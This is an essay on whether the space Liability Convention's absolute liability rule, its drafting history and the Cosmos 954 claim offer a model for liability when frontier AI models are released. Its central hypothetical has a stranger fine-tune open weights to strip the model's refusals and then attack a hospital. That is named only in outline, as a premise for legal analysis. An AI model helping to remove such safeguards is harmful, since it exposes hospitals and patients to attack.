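# Absolute liability for releasing a frontier AI model, tested against the space treaty's launching State rule

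## What the space treaty's rule is, and what it would mean for a model release

The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, sets out who pays when a satellite, a rocket or a piece of either does damage. For damage on the ground, the state that launched the object pays, whether or not anyone was careless. One hundred states had joined the treaty by 1 January 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The question is whether the same rule would suit the release of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

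Suppose a company in one country trains such a model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. A stranger trains the model further so that it no longer refuses to break into computers, then runs it. It gets into the network of a hospital abroad, scrambles the patient records and stops the pumps that deliver drugs. Two patients die, and the hospital spends months and a great deal of money restoring its systems. The police never find the stranger, and the company had taken every precaution usual in its business. Under ordinary rules, the hospital and the families would probably bear the loss, because they could not show that anyone they could sue was careless. Under a rule copied from the space treaty, they would have to show only that the company's model did the damage, and the company, or the state it works from, would pay.

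### Fault, strict and absolute liability

Under the ordinary rule, fault liability, a person who causes damage pays only if they were careless or acted wrongly. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the defendant's activity caused the damage, but not that the defendant was at fault. The defendant usually has some defences, such as war, natural disaster or the act of a third party. Absolute liability is strict liability with almost no defences.

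Blasting is the usual example of a dangerous activity that moved from the first standard to the stricter ones. On 27 November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for the City of New York set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. Spano sued over the wrecked garage without trying to show that the contractors had been careless. Since 1893, New York law had required proof of negligence unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the damaged property. The New York Court of Appeals abandoned that requirement in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969). The court accepted that blasting was lawful but reasoned that, because it carries a substantial risk however careful the blaster is, an innocent neighbour should not bear the cost of the damage.

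Spano did not win outright, though. The contractors' expert had blamed poor maintenance for the damage, and the court sent the case back for the lower court to weigh the evidence on cause. Removing the fault requirement does not make causation easier to prove, and it leaves causation as the issue most worth contesting.

Like the hospital case, *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978) involved a crime. In December 1973 four young men broke into an explosives store outside Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide a theft they had committed a day or two earlier. The store held about 80,000 pounds of explosives, and the blast damaged buildings two miles away and some further off. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies that leased and ran the store liable. They had created an unusual risk for the benefit of their own business, and the neighbours who suffered from it had done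 nothing to create it.

The Alaska judges called this absolute liability, but strict liability is the more exact name because the companies still had a defence. They would not have been liable if the thieves' act had been a highly extraordinary event. That defence failed because intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, and an explosion at the storage site was exactly the kind of harm that storing explosives threatens. An AI developer would have more grounds for this defence, since the damage to the hospital happened far from anything the developer ran and after a stranger had changed the product. But the developer gave the copies away on purpose, whereas the explosives were stolen.

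American states disagree even about liability for explosives. A New Mexico jury instruction, NMOneSource's *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*, makes anyone who uses explosives liable regardless of care, but leaves manufacture, storage and transport to negligence and nuisance law, so the Anchorage householders would have had a harder case there. Publishing a model seems closer to manufacturing explosives than to using them, so a developer would much prefer New Mexico's rule.

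The Supreme Court of Alaska thought that judges might need the six factors in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for hazards without a century of court decisions to draw on. The factors are the degree of risk, the gravity of the likely harm, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. For a frontier model, the gravity of the worst outcomes and the limits of what reasonable care can prevent arguably favour strict liability. The model's everyday usefulness counts against it, and the location factor makes little sense for a file that anyone can copy, so two competent judges could disagree about the same release.

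### The rule in the treaty's own terms

The Liability Convention, negotiated from 1962 to 1971, fixes the standard of liability in its text instead of leaving a judge to weigh it, and the standard depends on where the damage happens. Under Article II, a launching State is "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. Under Article III, a State whose space object damages another State's elsewhere, chiefly in orbit, is liable only if it, or someone it answers for, was at fault. Pedrazzi (2008), in the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, connects the absolute rule with the innocence of people on the ground and describes it as close to unique in international law. On Pedrazzi's reading, which other scholars dispute, the liability does not depend on any wrongful act. It rests on the idea that, because space activities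 benefit humankind and are dangerous, it is fair that those who conduct them make good the damage.

Article I defines "damage" as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of property or damage to it. In Pedrazzi's reading, the drafters mainly had in mind physical harm from an impact, or perhaps from contamination after one. Whether a satellite could cause "damage" by other means, such as radio waves, is still debated, and in any case the causal link has to be fairly direct. Article I also defines "space object" to include component parts and the launch vehicle, and commentators take the term to include debris.

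A "launching State" is a State that launches an object, a State that procures the launch (for example, by paying another State to launch its satellite), a State whose territory is used for the launch, or a State whose facility is used. One accident can therefore make four States liable, or more if several act together. The text does not mention private companies, but a company's launch still makes the State whose territory is used liable. On the prevailing view, the company's home State is liable too, because Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty attributes private space activities to it.

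When several States launch a space object together, Article V makes them jointly and severally liable. If the damage comes to $60 million, the claimant may collect all of it from whichever State can pay most easily. It is then up to that State to recover shares from its partners, under an agreement if they made one. Article IV extends this rule to collisions. If two space objects collide and the wreckage hurts people in a third State, the States that launched the objects are both absolutely liable to the third State for the damage on the ground. They divide the compensation between themselves according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish how much each was at fault.

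Article VI provides the only exoneration, or release from liability. A launching State is exonerated to the extent that it proves gross negligence or intent to cause damage by the claimant State or persons that State represents. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not a defence. On the plain words, sabotage by an outsider is not a defence either, since the article contains no exception for third parties. A State whose space activity broke international law cannot use the Article VI defence.

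Article VII of the treaty excludes the launching State's own nationals, along with foreigners who are taking part in the operation of the object or who have come to the launch or recovery area by invitation. Other victims need a State to claim for them, because only a State can claim under Article VIII. The State of nationality has the first right to claim, then the State where the damage happened, then the State of permanent residence. The claim goes through diplomatic channels, and nobody has to try the launching State's courts first. A victim may sue there instead, but while that suit is running, a State cannot present a claim under the treaty for the same damage.

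Under Article X, a State normally has one year to present a claim, counted from the damage or from the identification of the launching State. If it did not know of the damage, or could not tell whose object had caused it, it has a year from the day it found out or, with due diligence, should have found out. It can revise the amount claimed until a year after the full extent of the damage is known. The treaty does not cap that amount, and Article XII requires compensation that restores the victim to the condition he or she would have been in without the damage.

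Articles XIV to XX deal with a launching State that will not settle. One year after the claimant gives notice that it has submitted its documents, either side can demand a Claims Commission. Each side appoints one member within two months, and they choose the chairman jointly. If they cannot agree on a chairman within four months, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within two more months. If one side refuses to appoint its own member, the chairman can sit alone at the other side's request, so a State cannot block the proceedings by staying away. The commission then has a year to decide, which it may extend. If the launching State resists at every step, the claimant could wait about two and a half years for an award. The award binds only if both sides have agreed that it should. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith, which Pedrazzi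 regards as the treaty's main flaw. States had never set up a commission by 2008, when Pedrazzi's entry appeared. The one claim made under the treaty, Canada's over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, ended in a negotiated payment.

### Model releases, derivatives and agents

A developer can release a model in two ways. In an open-weight release, it publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and change the model without the developer seeing. The developer cannot recall the copies. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, so it keeps some control over the model, much as a satellite operator does over a satellite.

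People make derivative models from released ones in several ways. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small, chosen set of examples, usually for a tiny fraction of the original cost. The stranger in the hospital case used it to remove the refusals. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an older one. It copies no weights, so a person can distil a hosted model by sending it many requests and keeping the answers. Hosting therefore does not fully prevent others from making derivatives.

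An agent is a model that acts through software over many steps with little human direction. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action. The damage an agent can do depends heavily on the accounts and tools someone has connected to it.

Several parties may stand between the hospital and the original developer, who trained and first released the base model. A modifier alters a released model and passes the result on. A host stores and distributes a model, or runs it for others. A deployer uses a model in a product, service or agent. In the hospital case, the stranger both altered and deployed the model, and the site that supplied the download was a host. Space launches also involve many parties, but strangers do not ordinarily modify a satellite and launch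 copies of it.

### The case for borrowing from space law

The most direct proposal to apply space law to AI is a funding application posted in 2026 on Manifund, a website where donors pay for charitable projects. The applicant, a practising lawyer who advises companies on the EU's AI Act, calls commercial space law "structurally isomorphic" to frontier AI, meaning that the two problems have the same structure. The lawyer argues that in both fields, private firms deploy capabilities that put the whole world at risk, no state has clear territorial jurisdiction over the activity, and the harm falls on people who have no voice in the negotiations. The lawyer says states had to create space law from scratch for these reasons. Aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals are weaker precedents in the lawyer's view, because firms in those industries work under clear national jurisdiction and have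 physical assets that a state can reach, and any harm they cause is easier to trace.

This is a research plan that takes the shared structure as its premise. The applicant asked for $28,000 to fund three months' work towards a 40-page report, described as the first systematic analysis of its kind. A final report and an academic paper were due after a year. The applicant thinks the most likely failure is that too few experts from one of the two fields will agree to take part, which would turn the first report into a "gap analysis". The plan also covers compulsory insurance, directors' duties and contractual audit rights, which go well beyond the Liability Convention.

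The treaty's text makes the premise look weaker than the application admits. Nobody is sovereign in orbit, but the Convention applies a fault rule there. Its absolute rule applies on the surface of the Earth, where most victims live under a government and can reach its courts. AI developers also have offices, bank accounts and a state that can regulate them, so the hospital's problem is less that no state has jurisdiction than that the developer has no duty to pay and the hospital has no way to collect across a border. The application is also interested in private law, whereas the Convention regulates claims between governments and does not mention the firms. The comparison is still useful in a narrower sense, because in both cases somebody sends out, for their own benefit, a thing that can do harm in another country, and the people it harms had no part in the decision.

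Other writing that joins the two fields concerns AI aboard spacecraft. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space*, for instance, discusses whether a software developer's home state could be responsible for AI that others use in space. As in the hospital case, the people who wrote the software are not the people running it.

### Six questions for a model release

Any rule for the hospital case has to answer six questions, and an answer that works for one can spoil another.

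1. Who is liable? A faithful copy of the treaty would send the bill to the developer's home state. A rule that sends it to the developer keeps the standard and changes the payer. Copied word for word, "territory or facility" might also catch the state whose servers distributed the weights, or the host itself. The stranger has no obvious place in the scheme unless passing on an altered model counts as a new launch, and drafters of AI bills have had to face the same choice.

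2. For what damage? The two deaths fit the treaty's definition easily. The scrambled records are harder, because it is unclear that data is property or that an intrusion over a network is the kind of cause the drafters had in view. A rule confined to physical harm would miss much of what a misused model can do.

3. To whom? If the hospital stood in the developer's own country, the treaty's rule would give it nothing, and domestic law would have to fill the gap. A foreign hospital that had chosen to run the model itself would look rather like the foreigners who take part in operating a space object, and might go without compensation for that reason.

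4. With what defences? The stranger's alteration would be no defence under Article VI, however thorough it was. The developer could point only to the hospital's side, for instance to administrators who had ignored repeated warnings about an open door in their network, and it would have to prove gross negligence.

5. Up to what amount? Full restoration is a realistic promise when the debtor is a government. A company that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and the families then collect whatever its assets and insurance will cover.

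6. How is payment enforced? Under the treaty the hospital would have to persuade its own government to take up the claim, and the developer's state could decline to follow the award. A rule that let the hospital sue the developer directly would avoid the diplomats, but the hospital would then need a court with power over the developer and, if that court sat at home, another one abroad willing to enforce its judgment.

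## The negotiating record, 1962 to 1971: why states accepted absolute liability

Delegates at the United Nations argued over most of these questions for almost ten years. They agreed early that a launching State should pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault. They took far longer to agree on who counted as a launcher, how much it should pay and whether anyone could make it pay. Some of their reasons apply to a model release, others only in part. A few of the proposals they rejected would suit models better than the rule they adopted.

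### From the first proposal to the vote

In 1932, before there were any satellites, the European scholar Vladimir Mandl proposed unlimited liability for the owners and operators of space vehicles. Dembling, who sat on the US delegation in the 1960s, recalls the proposal in *A Liability Treaty for Outer Space Activities*, written in 1970 when the treaty was still unfinished. A temporary UN committee listed liability among the urgent legal problems of space in 1959, but the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed away from the committee because they objected to its membership and voting methods. The talks that led to the treaty began in 1962, when a permanent committee set up a Legal Sub-Committee.

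The United States made the first proposal on 8 June 1962, according to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, and laid it before the full committee that September. The text, printed in the United Nations' *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962), has five principles. Whoever launched a space vehicle would be liable for the injury and damage it caused on land, at sea or in the air. The claimant would not have to prove fault, although a tribunal could consider the care the victim should reasonably have taken. The claimant could bring a claim to the launching state without first going to its courts, but would have to do so within a reasonable time. The International Court of Justice would decide disputes unless the states agreed on another method.

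At the same session the Soviet Union proposed to reserve all space activity to governments. Its delegate later explained that this would prevent irresponsible acts. The proposal failed, but the delegates still negotiated largely as if governments would be the only launchers.

Belgium submitted a working paper in 1963, the United States and Hungary followed with full drafts in 1964, and India and Italy added theirs in 1968, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' list of documents. Hungary's draft represented the Soviet bloc's positions. Gaither, who prepared the US delegation's report on the 1965 session, blamed its poor results on Soviet unwillingness to reach new agreements with the Americans during the Vietnam War. In 1966 the delegates paused the liability talks to write the Outer Space Treaty. Its Article VII makes launching states "internationally liable" for damage but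 does not specify whether liability requires fault.

By the end of 1969 the General Assembly had expressed its "deepest dissatisfaction" with the delay. Herbert Reis, the chief US negotiator from 1967, wrote in the Journal of Space Law (1978) that there might never have been a convention if India had not invited the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium and Hungary to informal talks in New Delhi in March 1969. The Legal Sub-Committee adopted a draft on 29 June 1971. The General Assembly approved it on 29 November by 93 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining (United Nations, *1998th Plenary Meeting*, 1971).

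### Danger and the difficulty of proof

Hailbronner (1970), in *Liability for Damage Caused by Spacecraft*, found a general consensus for absolute liability in the 1968 and 1969 sessions. Many delegates supported it on the grounds that space activity is especially dangerous and that negligence is hard to prove.

Dembling explains the second reason, which was the difficulty of proving negligence. If a rocket stage fell on a farm, the farmer's government would have to find out which part had failed and show that carelessness had caused the failure. A spacecraft has many parts that depend on one another, and the launching state's own law might forbid it to disclose the data. Under an intermediate rule, which English and American courts sometimes apply, the court presumes carelessness from the accident itself and leaves the defendant to rebut the presumption. Dembling doubted that this would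 help enough, because a tribunal would still have to decide what a reasonable launcher would have done. Courts usually decide that from long experience of the activity, which nobody had in 1970, when the technology was changing fast and each mission had its own peculiarities.

Much of this applies to the hospital attacked with a modified model. The developer holds the records of how it trained and tested the model, and a court would have only a few years of practice to judge a reasonable developer by. In other ways the hospital is better placed than the farmer's government. If the weights are public, its experts can run the same model and see how easily a modifier can remove the refusals. A court can also order a company to produce documents, which it could hardly have done to a superpower. The intermediate rule might therefore work better for models than it would have for satellites. It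 would not help this hospital, though, because the developer had taken every usual precaution and could rebut the presumption by proving so.

The hospital would also have to prove causation, which the delegates could almost take for granted. In the debate on defences, the British and Indian delegates thought the only relevant question was whether the damage would have occurred but for the launching. When there is wreckage in a field, the answer is obvious. The hospital must first show which model the stranger used, and tests of model descent may or may not settle that. It must then answer the objection that the stranger would otherwise have downloaded a rival model and done the same damage. Absolute liability relieves the claimant of proving carelessness, but it would not remove either of these difficulties.

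The delegates accepted absolute liability for a hazard that was rare but potentially severe, and that care could not eliminate. Hailbronner thought the launch was the most dangerous moment, because a vehicle that crashes within 50 or 100 miles of the launching site may have as much as three-quarters of its fuel left to explode. Accidents to people on the ground were nevertheless very unlikely. By the end of March 1978, according to figures in the Journal of Space Law, 6,190 objects had fallen out of orbit, and searchers had found surviving fragments from fewer than 100 of them. NASA's administrator considered a person less likely to be hit by a piece of the Skylab space station than by a meteor.

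A similar case can be made for frontier models if the worst outcomes are bad enough, but it would not extend to the many small models that could never cause them. The comparison is weaker on the source of the danger, because a fueled rocket is dangerous whatever its owner intends, while a released model mostly does serious damage when a person chooses to misuse it. An AI agent can also do damage that nobody wanted, however.

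France's delegate added an argument from fairness, that justice favours a state whose part is purely passive over the launching state, which acts and benefits. Foster (1973), in *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, noticed a gap in this reasoning. Under common law, a business under strict liability usually passes the cost on to the community that benefits from its activity, but Foster saw no practical way to spread the losses from space accidents across the world this way.

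A company that sells access to a hosted model can raise its prices to cover liability, as common-law courts expect. This doesn't work for a company that gives its weights away, and much of the benefit goes to strangers who download them. Bulgaria's delegate had argued that if space activity benefits all mankind, all states should share its risks. The majority did not accept this for satellites, but the argument is stronger for free weights. Somebody still has to compensate the hospital, and the argument suggests a common fund, perhaps one that users of open-weight models pay into.

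Self-interest also helps to explain the consensus. Sierra Leone's delegate observed that liability mattered particularly to countries that launched nothing, since they were potential victims. The space powers were potential victims too. Reis described the basic American aim as prompt and fair payment to US citizens injured by falling pieces of foreign spacecraft. The United States accepted liability in return for the right to compensation. Governments could make the same bargain over AI, because a country with frontier developers also has hospitals that a foreign model could harm. Developers would gain much less, because each would take on a large new liability in exchange for protection that it shares with every other business in the country.

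### Bystanders and participants

The delegates did not apply absolute liability everywhere, and the United States took time to reach the final position. Its first draft left collisions between space objects out of the treaty, so each side would bear its own loss. Its revised draft instead made launching States absolutely liable for all damage, wherever it happened. According to Foster, this draft met with universal disapproval, and Mexico's delegate pointed out that it could produce absurd results.

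Suppose a satellite worth $5 million and a space laboratory worth $500 million destroy each other, and nobody is to blame. If each owner is absolutely liable to the other, the satellite's owner receives $5 million and pays $500 million. Dembling thought such a payment a windfall, since both states had taken on roughly the same risk. In 1968 the United States gave way and offered a text based on Hungarian and Japanese proposals. Fault would decide what the two states owed each other, and both would remain liable to anyone else harmed by the collision. Italy suggested presuming both states to be at fault, but other delegates rejected this. Evidence from orbit is so scarce that neither state could usually have rebutted the presumption, so the result would have been close to absolute liability.

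According to Hailbronner, the distinction exists because people on the ground cannot protect themselves from the risk, whereas those who operate spacecraft know the risks and can be presumed to have accepted them. For collisions between spacecraft and aircraft, Hailbronner wanted a presumption of fault, because the passengers had accepted no such risk and the pilot could not dodge. Hailbronner also thought a pilot should still take care near a launching site. Dembling preferred an ordinary fault rule. The final text treats people in aircraft like people on the ground. Italy's delegate said the treaty excludes foreigners who help to operate the space object because workers' compensation schemes would cover them. Foster found consent a better explanation, since the treaty also excludes invited observers, who have no employer to claim from.

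The principle is easy to apply to some losses from AI. A company that connects an agent to its own database and loses the data chose to use the agent, so its claim belongs under its contract or a fault rule. If two firms have their agents trade with each other and both lose money, they are in much the same position as two satellite operators after a collision. The patients in the hospital are bystanders, because they did not choose the model, did not know about it and could not protect themselves from it.

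The hospital falls somewhere between a participant and a helpless bystander. It did not accept the risk. Even if it used the same model to draft letters to patients, that would not make it a participant in the attack, just as benefiting from a satellite does not make a state a launching State. But unlike a farmer beneath a falling rocket stage, the hospital could partly protect itself by installing security updates, keeping backups where an intruder could not reach them and separating the drug pumps from the office network.

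The American proposal of 1962 would have considered whether the victim took ordinary care. The treaty reduces compensation only for gross negligence or intent on the victim's side. The earlier wording seems better suited to damage that passes through a computer network, at least where the claimant is an organisation that runs the network. It could reduce what the hospital recovers for its systems without reducing what the patients' families recover, since the patients had no control over the hospital's security.

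### Who counts as a launcher

Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state could be liable merely because somebody launched an object from its territory. In 1968 France tried to soften this by proposing primary liability for the state that launched the object or procured the launch, and only secondary liability for a state that had lent its territory or a facility. The lender would pay only if the claimant could not establish who had launched the object or if the launching state had not joined the convention. France feared that automatic liability would stop countries from lending their territory, and Brazil's delegate thought it unfair to place primary liability on a state with no active role.

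States that lent territory or facilities for a launch often did more, such as inspecting the safety arrangements on the launching ramp or taking some part in the project as a whole. Britain therefore proposed adding the words "which actively and substantially participates in the launching of a space object" to the French text. The United States objected that a state which lent territory or facilities was already liable under the Outer Space Treaty, even if it took no part in the launching. Italy's draft expressly counted such a state as a launching State.

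Supporters of equal liability made three replies to France. Australia and the United States doubted that a lender was often truly passive, and the American delegate added that a lender usually gained something from the arrangement. India and the United States pointed out that the lender could protect itself by contract. Australia had already done so when a European organisation arranged to test its rockets there and agreed to indemnify the Australian government against any loss or claim arising from its activities. Hailbronner sided with equal liability, partly because "substantial participation" is vague and partly because victims are safer when every state involved is liable to them.

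The final treaty followed this view, though lawyers would later dispute what it means to "procure" a launch. There were still limits on who could count as a launcher. Dembling thought a state should not be liable just for supplying a small component, placing a minor experiment on board or sending a technical observer, since too broad a rule might discourage cooperation. Foster also read the final definition as excluding states that merely sent observers or benefited from a launch.

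Equal liability rested on the assumption that the launchers would be few, known to one another and able to pay. That was a fair assumption at the time. By the count in the Journal of Space Law, the United States and the Soviet Union accounted for 10,565, or 98 per cent, of the 10,791 objects, including debris, that had been in Earth orbit by the end of March 1978. A state that had to pay a whole claim could expect to find its partner and seek a contribution from it.

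The original developer in the hospital case could not. If it were jointly and severally liable with the stranger, it would pay everything and then have a right to recover a share from someone the police cannot find. An indemnity clause in the licence for the weights would be worth little against an anonymous user with no money. The replies to France are also weaker for hosts. A website that automatically stores files for anyone who uploads them is much more passive than a government that opens a rocket range, and it may never have dealt with the uploader in person.

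France's rejected proposal fits this chain of parties better than the adopted rule does. Under it, the person who altered the model and ran the attack would be primarily liable, and the developer would pay only if the claimant could not identify that person or reach them under the same law. In the hospital case the developer would still pay, since nobody can identify the stranger. But if a large company had removed the refusals and sold the result to the attacker, that company would pay first, with the developer as guarantor. A drafter would need to add that the developer also pays when the modifier has no money. France did not need this condition because governments could be slow or unwilling to pay, but they did not usually go bankrupt over a single accident.

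Britain's test would be harder to use. Removing the refusals may take a tiny fraction of the work that went into the base model, yet it may be what makes the attack possible. A court could reasonably find that the developer, the modifier or both had participated "substantially". Dembling's exception for small components does not help the developer, because the base model supplied most of the capability the attacker used. The exception would more naturally protect someone who had contributed a few training examples to the base model.

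### Channelling and the missing register

Some of these disputes would have disappeared if the delegates had put all the liability on one party. Nuclear law already did this in the 1960 convention on nuclear liability in Europe, which allows victims to claim only against the operator of the installation. The operator can recover from somebody else only if that person meant to cause the damage or had agreed by contract to bear it. Hailbronner saw a great practical advantage in channelling liability this way, because one party insures the whole risk and the others involved don't have to insure against the same accident.

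The obstacle to channelling liability to the operator was that victims might not be able to identify it. Channelling frees everyone else from liability, so those victims would have nobody to claim against. With joint and several liability, a victim need only identify one of the states involved. Hailbronner concluded that it would be difficult to make the operator liable without compulsory international registration of space objects. Since 1961 the General Assembly had asked states to report their launches to the UN, but reporting was voluntary, and for military reasons states did not want to register everything. France had proposed a separate registration treaty, and Italy's draft required a launching State to enter each object in its own register or register it with the UN. States later concluded a registration convention, which entered into force in 1976, four years after the Liability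 Convention.

A register would not have satisfied some critics of channelling. Hailbronner cites a lawyer named Malik, who argued that channelling causes confusion in joint ventures and frees the state that provides the facilities from liability. Dembling mentions a more modest use of registration, in which partners in a launch could file their agreement on shares with the UN Secretary-General. Claimants would then recover only the stated share from each partner. If a partner failed to pay on time, joint and several liability would return.

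There is no compulsory worldwide register of AI models either, but its absence has a different effect. Few developers make frontier models, and they usually announce their releases, so if a rule channelled liability to the original developer, the possible defendants would be easy to list. It would be harder to connect the copy that did the damage to one of them. A register of original releases would help only if an investigator could recover the copy and match it to an entry, and a third party who altered the model would be unlikely to register the altered version.

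The US Air Force tracked objects in orbit whether or not anyone had registered them, so it was often possible to work out whose satellite had come down. No equivalent system tracks copies of a model from one computer to another. For a hosted model, the developer's or host's logs might identify whose model it was, if a court could obtain them. For downloaded weights, the case for channelling liability depends on how well tests can identify the original model after somebody has altered it.

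Malik's objection remains even if the tests work perfectly. A rule that makes the original developer the only defendant would free from liability the host that distributed the dangerous version and the company that sold it, though either might have prevented the damage more cheaply than the developer. The nuclear convention's exceptions would let the developer recover from a modifier who intended the harm, but not from one who was reckless, unless a contract provided for it.

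### Defences, nuclear damage and caps

Poland and Canada suggested a defence for damage caused by the act of a third party. Hungary wanted one for natural disasters, and the Soviet bloc generally supported one for overwhelming outside events. Most delegates thought such exceptions would defeat the treaty's purpose. Hungary offered to remove natural disasters from its draft after others complained that the term was vague. The treaty has no defence for sabotage because delegates raised the matter and left it out, which supports the plain reading of Article VI.

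A developer could reasonably argue for reopening the question. Sabotage of a satellite is unlikely, but many strangers alter open weights, which makes the defence more important to the developer. The developer also deserves it less, because enabling people to alter the model is one of the purposes of releasing it. If a court excused developers whenever a third party had altered or misused a model, the rule would cover hardly any of the cases where someone might want it.

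Hungary proposed leaving nuclear damage to a separate treaty, and the Soviet bloc, apart from Czechoslovakia, supported the proposal. They argued that nuclear damage raised special problems about limits, joint responsibility and the time allowed for claims. Canada and the United States replied that a claimant would have serious difficulty separating nuclear damage from the effects of an impact or explosion. India was willing to accept the exclusion if the space powers promised to keep nuclear material out of space. In the end the delegates included nuclear damage without a special limit.

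The Canadian and American reply applies to proposals to limit a liability rule for AI models to physical injury. In the hospital, the same intrusion scrambled the records and stopped the pumps, and either could have caused part of the harm to patients. If the rule covered only the pumps, the families would have to separate the two causes before they could collect. But purely digital losses can spread to many claimants at once, so a drafter who included them would have more reason to consider a cap on total liability.

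The delegates disagreed for years about limits on liability. Hailbronner names only the American draft as containing a cap. Foster also counts the Hungarian draft, perhaps because Foster cites the 1964 version, while Hailbronner was describing the drafts under discussion in 1968 and 1969. Neither draft gave a figure. The Americans pointed out that other treaties on liability without fault had limits, such as $15 million in the 1960 nuclear convention and 1,500 million francs in the 1962 convention on nuclear ships. They thought a limit could be set high enough to cover all foreseeable damage and revised from time to time.

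A large majority opposed limits on liability. Austria and France doubted that anyone could calculate a realistic figure for a technology that was still developing. Iran's delegate warned that launching States might take less care if they knew the most they could lose. India and Japan rejected the comparison with other treaties that limited liability, because space law had no inspection rules or safety standards. The United Arab Republic and Britain said those treaties were different because they made private operators pay rather than states. Several delegates would have accepted a very high limit if a state could still claim the excess under general international law, and the United States seems to have been willing to agree. The majority prevailed, and the treaty set no limit.

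Two of the arguments against a cap apply differently when the payer is an AI company. The British and Egyptian point was a good reason to leave a treaty between states uncapped, but it doesn't support unlimited liability for a company, which can go bankrupt. The Indian and Japanese point suggests that if developers asked for a cap like those in nuclear law, governments could ask them to accept nuclear law's inspections and safety standards in return.

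Hailbronner expected private companies to enter space in large numbers and thought insurance would then be unavoidable. One proposal Hailbronner discussed, based on German nuclear law, would have required launchers to buy insurance in proportion to the risk, up to the amount the market offered on reasonable terms. A similar rule for AI would give accident victims a dependable first payment but leave open who pays for larger losses.

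### Whose law, and who decides

Delegates also had to choose which law would determine the amount of compensation. Hungary and the Soviet Union wanted the law of the launching State. Others objected that a state could then pass a statute to reduce what it owed. Canada suggested the claimant state's law, but the claimant could then pass a statute to increase its award. Belgium, France, Iran, Sweden and others favoured the law of the place where the damage happened. The treaty refers instead to international law and the principles of justice and equity, wording close to that of the American and Italian drafts.

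A rule that lets the hospital sue a company would require a similar choice. The developer's home country might pass a statute protecting an industry it values, and the hospital's country might make foreign developers pay more than its own. The treaty's formula avoids both problems, but it gives an ordinary court little guidance on how to value a month without patient records. The law of the place of damage would be easier to apply, provided that foreign and domestic developers were treated the same.

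Delegates disagreed most over whether decisions on claims should be binding. Western delegates wanted a third party to settle any claim that negotiation had not resolved. The Soviet bloc refused compulsory and binding decisions, and Hungary proposed a committee with equal numbers from each side, which could easily have ended in a tie. The two sides compromised on the Claims Commission, whose awards are binding only if the parties agree. Foster thought there would probably have been no convention without this concession.

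Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstained because they thought the treaty did too little for claimants. According to Foster, they doubted that the articles on compensation and the settlement of disputes were adequate. Absolute liability was not among their stated objections. Canada proposed an amendment allowing any state to declare that it would treat awards as binding towards any other state that had done the same. It withdrew the amendment after the sponsors put a similar statement in the resolution approving the treaty, according to the United Nations' *International Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1971).

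States accepted absolute liability together with a procedure that allowed a launching State to refuse the result. The vote of 93 to none is therefore not proof that states will readily accept strict duties to pay for damage caused by dangerous technology. A rule that ordinary courts could enforce would bind AI companies more tightly than the treaty bound governments, and the companies would probably resist it harder.

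Canada joined the treaty in 1975 and made the declaration it had proposed, as its entry in the United Nations treaty series shows. Sweden did so in 1976, and Austria, which had voted in favour, in 1980. Such a declaration has effect only between states that have both made one. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Convention on International Liability for Damage caused by Space Objects*, lists neither the United States nor Russia among the parties with declarations of any kind, so Canada could not have used its declaration against either of the two states whose space objects were most likely to fall on its territory.

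## The only claim: Cosmos 954, 1978 to 1981

In 1978, about three years after Canada joined the Convention, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada. Canada's claim for the clean-up is still the only one any State has made under the Convention. The Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own, and Canada did not have to prove carelessness. Even so, the two governments took more than three years from the crash to agree on a sum, and they never agreed on what counts as damage. Much of the hospital's claim would depend on that same question.

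### The crash and the search

Cosmos 954 was a naval reconnaissance satellite that tracked ships by radar. It needed a reactor because the radar worked only from a low orbit, about 240 to 270 kilometres up, where drag from the thin air on large solar panels would have brought the satellite down too early (Pietkiewicz 2023, *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice*). At the end of the mission, a rocket motor was supposed to push the reactor into a much higher orbit, where it would stay for at least 250 years. If that failed, the designers expected the heat of re-entry to destroy the reactor.

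The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 18 September 1977 and lost control of it on 28 October. The command to move the reactor to the higher orbit never got through. American trackers worked out that it would come down in late January. According to Pietkiewicz, the United States questioned the Soviet Union about it on 12 and 17 January and alerted Canada and other friendly governments on 18 January. The Soviet Union gave Canada no warning. On 24 January 1978 the satellite entered the atmosphere north of the Queen Charlotte Islands, off Canada's Pacific coast, and scattered radioactive debris over parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan.

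Canada described what followed in its statement of claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). On the day of the crash a Canadian official asked the Soviet ambassador for urgent details of the reactor. The ambassador replied that Moscow had thought any surviving parts might fall near the Aleutian Islands and that any pollution would be slight. He also offered to send Soviet specialists. Canada declined and repeated its questions on 27 January and three more times by mid-April. It asked, among other things, what the fuel consisted of, how it was shielded and how far the debris might have spread. The Soviet embassy gave some technical details on 21 March and more useful ones on 31 May.

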